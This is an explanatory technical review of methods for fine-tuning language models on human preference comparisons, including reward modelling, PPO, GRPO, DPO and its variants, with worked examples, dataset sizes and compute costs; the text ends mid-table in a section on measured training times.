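# Fine-tuning language models on limited human preferences: sample efficiency, compute and robustness of the main methods

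## Learning from human comparisons: the basic setup

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), describes the two stages that usually come first. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, over a very large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers, which typically come from human experts and sometimes from a stronger model. Human comparisons are far scarcer than pre-training text because someone has to read both answers and decide, so developers want training methods that get as much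 as possible out of each comparison.

### Why compare answers at all

Reinforcement learning can take a system beyond imitation, but it needs a reward, a number that rates each outcome. The rules of Go supply one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text, but no rule scores the finished answer. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because software can check a final result or run tests. The pace and plot of a story, an example from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), are much harder to check, so the reward has to come from human judgement.

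People could supply that judgement by writing more example answers, but writing answers is harder than judging them. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a core reason preference data works so well is that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Annotators could also mark each answer out of five, but they would all have to share a standard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) decided against scoring single answers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* because they could not enforce one standard across their human and machine annotators.

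A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer the annotator preferred. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The label marks the polite answer as preferred, but does not record by how much, why, or whether that answer is good. Lambert points out that a label can be useful even when both answers are wrong, because it marks one as better than the other.

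A single preference label can combine several people's judgements. For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. They kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded pairs where those three still diverged widely. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three judgements and rounded the result. Some pairs came out tied, and the team left them out of training.

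### From comparisons to scores

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y).

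To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects its scores with the labels. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, under which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, so the lower-scoring answer should still be chosen in about 27 of 100 comparisons, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that an annotator perceives each answer's true reward plus random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a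 longer tail on one side).

Training then fits the scores to make the observed labels as likely as possible, by minimising −log σ(difference) over the pairs, where the difference is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The absolute level of a score has no meaning, because the loss depends only on differences and adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change it.

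The assumption is convenient but somewhat crude. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert objects that one number must represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all at once, and that people's preferences shift with context and framing. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. This is a case of misspecification, in which no setting of a model's parameters can represent the true reward or the best policy.

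### The shared objective

Given a reward, the obvious next step is to train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. Taken literally this goes wrong, because the learned reward is only an estimate, and a policy free to go anywhere can find answers that score well and read badly. Past some point, raising the learned reward lowers true quality, which is known as over-optimisation. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

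maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the policy's answers to them. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Lambert's *Lecture 6* explains that the policy barely moves when β is large, but is free to deviate and can over-optimise when β is small.

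The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of β easier to see:

best π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives the better one 10% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher, the best policy gives it about 11% of the time with β at 10, 23% with β at 1, and 99.96% with β at 0.1. The last setting works well if the reward model is right about which answer is better, but if it is wrong, the policy will give the worse answer almost every time. No setting of β can make the policy give an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy.

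Real prompts have too many possible answers to compute Z(x) directly. The main methods avoid this computation in different ways. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples answers and scores them, while DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### How limited is "limited"?

Public preference datasets contain from about ten thousand to a few hundred thousand human comparisons. The table's figures for the two HelpSteer sets come from Wang and colleagues, and those for MultiPref come from *ResponseRank* (2025). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for PRISM, HH-RLHF and its own dataset, Community Alignment.

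| Dataset | Comparisons | People judging each one |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5 |
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | varies; at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The "size" of a preference dataset can mean its number of prompts, pairs or individual judgements. MultiPref, for example, has 5,323 prompts, 10,461 pairs and roughly 42,000 judgements. In much larger datasets, machines usually did most of the labelling. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs, of which fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification.

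Prices vary even more than sizes. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. At $1 to $10 each, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $10,000 to $100,000. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives a slightly lower estimate of $0.67 per comparison, based on Google Cloud's list price for classification work, about 11 cents per 50 words, and 304 words of text. That estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher rates that experts charge.

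Liu and colleagues report a cost of only $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Their annotators concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and could consult language models and search engines, which probably explains much of the saving. At the team's rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, 10,000 comparisons would still take about a month.

Comparisons of long answers are much more expensive to label. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) asks annotators to read two complete research reports and spend 10 to 15 minutes on average per pair, with at least three people judging each pair. With three annotators, one label takes 30 to 45 minutes of labour. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and at those wages the label would cost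 $14 to $68. Lambert describes a vendor contract of around $500,000 as a smaller one, and expects the buyer to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems.

### Sample efficiency and what it leaves out

Sample efficiency is the quality a method reaches for a given number of human labels. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the goal was to produce behaviour they preferred with as few queries to them as possible. If one method needs 5,000 labels to reach a certain quality and another needs 10,000, the first is twice as sample-efficient at that level. The ranking may reverse at a different level, so a claim about sample efficiency needs to specify the label budget.

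Compute efficiency is the quality reached for a given amount of computation, and a method can have high compute efficiency but low sample efficiency, or the reverse. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a rented chip and cost $1.75. Human annotation of the same number of examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000, at the $0.50 to $1.00 per example that the paper cites. The run used short school mathematics problems and a light form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights, so computation looks cheaper here than it would with longer examples or full fine-tuning. The gap is still wide enough that a developer might use several times the compute to save a tenth of the labels.

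Some methods also use unlabelled prompts, which comparisons between methods can easily overlook. Zeng and colleagues list the prompts for reinforcement learning as a dataset separate from the preference pairs. Once a reward model exists, the policy can generate new answers to prompts no annotator has seen, and the reward model can score them without more human labels. A method that trains only on the labelled pairs cannot use these extra prompts. If two methods each get 10,000 pairs and one also gets 50,000 prompts, that method has more data even though both have the same number of labels.

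### Three kinds of robustness

With few labels, flaws in them matter more, and a method can be robust to one flaw and fragile under another.

Robustness to wrong labels means that the fine-tuned model stays good even when some labels mark the worse answer as better. Liu and colleagues had people relabel pairs without help from language models and compared the results with carefully verified human labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 81% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and on 76% of subjective ones. Not every mismatch is an error, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts frequent disagreement when two answers are close in quality, and on matters of taste there may be no correct answer. Mistakes on clear-cut pairs do more damage, since they contradict the scores that the rest of the data supports.

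Even when every label is correct, the labelled pairs can omit what people want, so methods also need to be robust to the mix of pairs. Coverage describes how well the labelled answers include the kinds of answers a good policy would give. Zhang and colleagues tested its effect by trying to steer Llama models towards particular values, such as traditional over secular ones. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge pick the answer in each set that better fitted the target value. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, SFT, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) all produced models that beat the original at rates close to chance. When a single model was told to write four answers reflecting diverse values, win rates rose to around 70–90%. The same judge labelled the data and graded the results in both conditions, so the difference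 in win rates came from the candidate answers. The experiment did not measure whether people would like the resulting models' answers.

Robustness to new prompts means that quality carries over to requests unlike those in the training data. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, left out code and every language but English, though users will send a policy trained on it requests for code and requests in other languages. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench, a popular test, with their scores on seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer tests did not consistently improve, and some fell. This is indirect evidence of poor robustness to new prompts, because the newer tests also differ from RewardBench in format and difficulty, and a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to the quality of the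 policies trained on it.

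## How the methods turn comparisons into training updates

Each label records that one answer beat another. Every method converts these labels into a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model fits them better. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Two-stage RLHF uses the labels to train a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on that model's scores. Ranking losses and direct preference methods skip the reinforcement learning and compute a loss from the probabilities the policy gives the labelled answers.

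### Fitting the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the full two-stage procedure OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The reward model began as a copy of the SFT model. OpenAI removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a score instead. For each pair, it used the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where A is the preferred answer and B is the other.

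To collect labels faster, the team showed annotators between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in as many as K − 1 separate updates. The team instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses. Without this averaging, as Lambert explains, prompts with more answers would contribute more to the total loss because they produce more pairs. A count of pairs can overstate how much information the labels provide, since 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 pairs on separate prompts.

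### PPO, step by step

OpenAI's annotators ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and the reinforcement learning stage used another dataset of 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For language models, PPO repeatedly samples answers, scores them, estimates advantages and updates the model.

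The policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch. These samples are on-policy, so the training data change as the policy does.

The reward model scores each finished answer. The training code also subtracts a KL penalty at every token, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference policy's. Over the whole answer, these penalties sum to β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), whose average is the penalty in the shared objective.

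**Estimating advantages.** The score arrives only at the end, but the update has to assign credit to individual tokens. A further network, the value model, predicts the total reward still to come from each point in the answer. Write V_t for its prediction just before token t, and r_t for the reward at that token (the KL penalty, plus the score if the token is the last one). The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the value model predicted:

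δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

advantage_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

The constant γ discounts later rewards, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the rewards that actually followed rather than on the value model's next prediction. Suppose a three-token answer scores 2, the KL penalty is negligible, γ is 1, and the value model predicts 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 before each token in turn. The δ values are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.2. With λ at 1, the advantages are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.2, which is the final score minus each prediction. With λ at 0, they equal the δ values, and the second token's advantage is negative because the predicted reward fell after it. The value model learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions. OpenAI initialised it from the reward model.

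**Updating.** PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within limits. Let the ratio be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The objective is then:

maximise: average of min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε. If a token starts with a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, the objective improves until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat once the probability drops below 0.08. The minimum in the formula keeps clipping from blocking corrections. For example, if the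 probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pushes the probability back up.

Clipping lets PPO make several passes over one batch of answers before sampling new ones. Schulman and colleagues report that, without such a limit, repeated steps on the same samples often led to destructively large updates.

Clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the current batch, but that policy is replaced at every cycle. A policy could take hundreds of small, clipped steps and still end up far from where it started, so clipping alone does not prevent over-optimisation. The KL penalty, by contrast, penalises distance from the frozen reference policy throughout the run. OpenAI also trained a version that mixed some pre-training text into the updates, to recover performance lost on standard language tests.

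### Removing the value model

The value model adds a second large network to train and store. *Back to Basics* (2024) treats the whole answer as a single action and returns to REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE samples an answer and moves the weights in this direction:

r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, so the step makes the answer more likely in proportion to its reward. If all the rewards are positive, the step pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, most strongly for the best one. The policy still improves on average over many samples, but a single batch gives a noisy estimate of the right direction. Subtracting a baseline (a typical reward for that prompt) from each reward reduces the noise.

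REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) obtains a baseline by sampling several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For four answers with made-up scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the calculations give:

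| Reward-model score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

Within one prompt, the two columns differ only in scale, but across prompts the difference can be large. If the scores were 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, the RLOO advantages would be a hundred times smaller, while the GRPO advantages would not change. GRPO can therefore turn tiny score differences, which may be just reward-model errors, into full-sized updates. If all four scores are equal, the rewards contribute nothing to the update in either method.

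In the protocols from the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, RLOO takes a plain gradient step after each batch. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO-based RLHF subtracts it from the reward. RLOO and GRPO both give every token in an answer the same advantage, so neither estimates how much each part of the answer contributed to the score. Both still need a reward model or another source of scores, such as a program that checks mathematical results.

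### Ranking losses

In spring 2023, several groups proposed dropping reinforcement learning and training the policy to put answers in the right order. The common idea is to treat the policy's own log-probability for an answer as that answer's score. A long answer nearly always has a lower total log-probability than a short one, because each extra token multiplies in another number below 1. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, therefore divide by the number of tokens:

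s(y) = log π(y | x) / (number of tokens in y)

For each pair in which answer i ranks below answer j, the RRHF ranking loss adds:

max(0, s(y_i) − s(y_j))

If the worse answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 and the better one −1.2, the loss is 0.3. It falls to zero as soon as the two are level, and the ranking term then leaves the pair alone. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, require a gap as well as the right order. Their ranking term uses total log-probabilities:

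max(0, δ − log π(A | x) + log π(B | x))

In this formula, δ is a fixed margin, unrelated to the δ_t of PPO. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1, so the loss reaches zero only when the preferred answer is at least 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) handles a complete ranking at once. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, use the same length-normalised score s as RRHF. For answers y_1 to y_n, ordered from best to worst, their loss is:

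sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of: −log( e^s(y_k) / (e^s(y_k) + … + e^s(y_n)) )

The first term of the loss contrasts the best answer with all the others. The next drops the best answer and contrasts the second-best with those that remain, and so on down the list. If three answers have scores of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.5, the best has a 41% share in the first contrast, which adds 0.89 to the loss. The second-best has a 57% share against the worst, which adds 0.55. The formula matches the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which a person ranks a list by repeatedly picking the best of what is left. With two answers, the loss reduces to −log σ(s(A) − s(B)).

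The methods also get different numbers of contrasts from a list of answers, though none of them adds new human information. For eight ranked answers, RRHF compares all 28 pairs, while PRO makes seven contrasts, each between one answer and all those ranked below it. One version of SLiC-HF samples eight answers and runs a knockout tournament, in which a ranking model selects the better of two answers in each match. The seven matches yield seven training pairs, and two answers that both lose in the first round are never compared.

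PRO and RRHF use the order of the answers but largely ignore how much better one is than another. Song and colleagues offer an optional refinement when a reward model has scored the answers. They divide each lower-ranked answer's s by a temperature, which is the reciprocal of the gap between its reward and that of the higher-ranked answer it is contrasted with. This penalizes much worse answers more heavily than slightly worse ones.

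None of these losses contains a frozen reference policy. To keep the text fluent, all three add an SFT term, which raises the probability of a good answer. RRHF and PRO apply it to the top-ranked answer, and SLiC-HF applies it to an example answer from the SFT data or to the best of the sampled candidates. Zhao and colleagues describe this term as keeping the model near the SFT model, much as a KL penalty would. The term's weight must also be chosen. Yuan and colleagues add the two losses without weighting them, whereas Song and colleagues raise the SFT weight from 0.05 for two answers to 0.8 for five.

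Ranking losses remove the need for a reward model only if people rank every answer used in training. Yuan and colleagues took four answers from the starting model, added the two in the dataset, and had an existing reward model score all six. Song and colleagues also used a reward model to sort their longer lists. Only the simplest setting, such as Zhao and colleagues' SLiC-HF-direct, trains on the human-labelled pairs alone. Zhao and colleagues note the drawback that other models may have written the labelled answers, which can look quite unlike anything the policy would write.

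### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also train directly on labelled pairs, but they derive their loss from the KL-penalised objective. The derivation starts from the exact solution of that objective and runs it backwards, asking which reward would make a given policy the best one:

1. π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)
2. r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)
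3. r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))
4. P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))
5. DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) )

We get line 2 by taking logarithms of line 1 and solving for the reward. We then subtract the reward of one answer from that of the other to get line 3. Z(x), which can't be computed, cancels out because it depends only on the prompt. Line 4 is the Bradley-Terry model. To get line 5, we substitute line 3 into line 4, treat π as the policy to train, and take the negative logarithm.

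The resulting loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does fit a reward model, which is the policy itself, though people often miss this.

Writing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences DPO can express, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be put in this form by adding a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, which a network with a fixed number of weights cannot do.

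Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint holds at the optimum of the DPO loss but not during training. PPO samples new answers and penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model on them. The DPO loss is computed only on the labelled answers, so it does not directly measure changes in the probability of other answers.

In the original procedure, the SFT model writes both answers in each pair and people label them. If the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference policy, so that the reference policy is closer to the source of the data. They also give a version for longer rankings, which is equivalent to using the PRO contrasts with the implicit reward as the score. According to Lambert, practitioners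 use it far less than the version for pairs.

### One pair through the DPO loss

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a total log-probability of −60 and the other answer −55, and β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. The table shows the loss at this starting point and at other points the policy might reach, with all the numbers made up for illustration.

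| State of the policy | Preferred answer | Other answer | Difference in implicit reward | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the wrong way | −65 | −50 | −1.0 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Start of training | −60 | −55 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better | −59 | −57 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Well separated | −55 | −80 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both less likely | −70 | −100 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

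In the "well separated" row, the preferred answer has gained 5 relative to the reference policy (from −60 to −55) and the other has lost 25 (from −55 to −80). The difference is 30, and multiplying by β gives 3.0. The Bradley-Terry probability is σ(3.0) = 0.95, and −log 0.95 is about 0.05.

The last column explains how training slows down. The gradient of the loss is:

−β × σ(implicit reward of B − implicit reward of A) × (∇ log π(A | x) − ∇ log π(B | x))

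Moving against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The σ term in the middle is the weight in the table. It starts at 0.50, approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a large margin, and shrinks towards zero if the policy ranks it correctly by a large margin. The policy therefore learns most from the pairs it still ranks wrongly, which is useful unless those pairs are mislabelled. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

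"Right" here means right relative to the reference policy, so a low loss does not guarantee that the policy will produce the preferred answer. In the "slightly better" row, the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, but the policy is still about seven times as likely to write the other one (e² ≈ 7.4).

In the bottom row, the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference policy, but the loss is the lowest in the table because the other answer has fallen much further. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that no annotator has judged. Lambert describes this fall in both probabilities as one of DPO's core issues and says its practical effect is not well understood.

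### What IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO change

Many later methods keep the outline of DPO and alter one part of it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the open-ended loss with a fixed target. Let d be the difference between the two log-ratios, which is the implicit-reward difference before multiplying by β. In the form given by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, the loss is:

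(d − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for d is 5. In the "well separated" row above, d is 30. DPO would increase d only slightly for that pair, whereas IPO would pull it back towards 5. This difference matters when the labels on a pair are unanimous, because no finite gap in reward makes a preference completely certain under the Bradley-Terry model, so the DPO loss can always fall further by increasing d. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every pair in them unanimous.

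Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labeled "good" or "bad" instead of preference pairs, and the good answers need not share prompts with the bad ones. Raheja and Pochhi describe the loss as a weighted sum of one term for good answers and another for bad ones. The terms are asymmetric, following prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh losses more heavily than gains. KTO still uses a reference policy. A developer could split preference pairs into good and bad examples for KTO, but this would assume that every preferred answer is good, when some may be poor.

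Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) does away with the reference policy. It scores answers by average log-probability per token, as RRHF and PRO do, and asks for a margin γ (not the discount in PPO):

−log σ( β × s(A) − β × s(B) − γ )

Suppose the preferred answer in the worked example has 40 tokens and an average log-probability of −1.5 at the start of training, while the other has 50 tokens and an average of −1.1. DPO starts every pair at a difference of zero, but SimPO starts this pair at a negative difference because the policy already gives the other answer a higher average log-probability. With β at 1 and γ at 0, SimPO's formula is exactly the two-answer version of PRO without its SFT term, so the distinction between ranking losses and direct methods is partly historical.

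Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage as well as the reference policy. Its loss adds an SFT term on the preferred answer to a preference term:

−log π(A | x) − λ × log σ( log odds(A) − log odds(B) )

The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p), and λ sets the weight of the preference term. The probability of a whole answer is so small that 1 − p would be indistinguishable from 1, so p is the length-normalised probability, e^s(y). For the answers above, p is 0.22 and 0.33, which gives odds of 0.29 and 0.50. Combining the SFT and preference terms lets a single training run teach the model both to answer in the desired style and to prefer the better answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that the odds ratio does not require combining them. They run SFT first, drop the SFT term from the loss, and multiply the log-odds by their own coefficient β to control the strength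 of the preference training.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO are pairwise losses. They depend on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. A pointwise loss assesses each answer separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues use Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) as their simplest example, with this preference term:

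−log π(A | x) − log(1 − π(B | x))

The left part of the ASFT loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, regardless of the other answer's probability, and the right part falls when the other answer becomes less likely. In the worked example where both probabilities dropped, the DPO loss was close to zero, but the left part of the ASFT loss would have risen. KTO is also pointwise, and its labels apply to single answers rather than pairs.

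A scorer can also be trained on either single responses or pairs. Zhao and colleagues built a pointwise reward model by splitting each human comparison in two and training a network to output "Good" for the preferred summary and "Bad" for the other. Their pairwise ranking model read both summaries together and output "A" or "B" to indicate which was better.

A preference label records only that one answer beat another, so it supports a pairwise interpretation more directly than a pointwise one. A pointwise loss adds the assumption that the winner is good and the loser bad. If both answers to a mathematics question are wrong, it rewards one of them as though it were right. A pairwise loss can also make that answer more likely, but making the worse answer less likely reduces the loss equally well. The drawback is that the pairwise loss does not fix the overall level of either probability.

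The pairwise methods update the model in similar directions when β is small. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the gradients of IPO and SimPO point in the same direction as DPO's, provided all three handle length normalisation the same way. When β is very small, every pair gets nearly the same weight, however well the policy already ranks it. The methods differ more as β grows because each has its own rule for when the policy has trained enough on a pair.

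### Which methods developers use

Developers have used both reinforcement learning and direct methods. Lambert dates DPO's spread to the Zephyr-β model of October 2023, after practitioners discovered that DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates. He lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B, all from 2024, among the models trained with DPO or a variant. SLiC-HF came out slightly earlier than DPO but never caught on, which he attributes to both luck and effectiveness. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method chosen partly because it needs no value model, which is typically as large as the policy.

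More recently, the methods have tended to coexist rather than replace one another. Lambert writes that developers of leading models still use direct methods extensively because they are simple. He expects reasoning models, which developers train mainly with reinforcement learning, to draw investment back towards reinforcement learning for preferences. In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues present PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO and DPO as state of the art, and note that practitioners use both PPO and REINFORCE. RRHF and PRO are now mainly of historical interest as separate methods, though SimPO still uses their length-normalised score.

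## What each method costs to run

Direct methods appeal to developers partly because they need less hardware. The memory and compute a method needs depend on how many models it keeps in memory and how often it runs each one. They also depend heavily on whether the method generates new answers during training.

### Counting models and passes

Most developers train on GPUs, and GPU memory is the first limit. A model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. AdamW, which Zeng and colleagues describe as the default optimiser for aligning language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. In a common set-up, each trained parameter takes up 16 bytes, compared with 2 for a frozen parameter. The 16 bytes include 2 for the parameter's value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the value and 4 for each average.

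A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB during training and 16 GB when frozen. The table totals these amounts for each method, assuming all models are the same size. The last column estimates computation, counting a forward pass (which produces a network's outputs) as 1 unit and a backward pass (which produces the gradients) as 2.

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory | Passes per answer |
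|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reward model, reference policy | 288 GB | 8, plus generation |
| RLOO, GRPO | policy | reward model, reference policy | 160 GB | 5, plus generation |
| DPO, IPO | policy | reference policy | 144 GB | 4 |
| SimPO, ORPO | policy | none | 128 GB | 3 |

An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so PPO needs at least four of them here and the direct methods at least two. Training the reward model for PPO takes 128 GB, but that happens earlier and does not add to peak memory use.

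Real runs need more memory than these totals, which leave out activations (the intermediate results a network stores for the backward pass) and the working memory for generation. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 88.9 GiB on each of eight GPUs, or more than 700 GiB in all. The calculation used for the totals gives about 126 GB for a policy and reference policy of that size.

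### Why generation dominates

By this count, PPO does about as much arithmetic on one sampled answer as DPO does on a pair. PPO takes much longer to run because it has to generate its answers during training. A model can process a finished answer in a single pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token of a new one. During generation, the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating.

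*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) timed an online version of DPO, in which the policy writes new answers and a reward model picks the better of each pair. With answers capped at 512 tokens, generation took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%.

Dropping the value model saves memory but does not always save computation. The GRPO run above sampled 16 answers per prompt, which took 80 passes per prompt, not counting generation, compared with 8 for PPO with a single answer. However, PPO's value model can need pretraining. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports that this one-time step takes about 0.5 GPU-hours for mathematics and about 50 for agents that work in a computer terminal.

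### Measured training times

*Tulu 3* (2024), *TUR-DPO* (2026) and Ivison and colleagues' comparison all report times for both PPO and DPO. Raheja and Pochhi's January 2026 survey instead gives general estimates that PPO costs 4 to 8 times as much as SFT and DPO costs 1.5 times as much.

| Source | PPO | DPO | PPO relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
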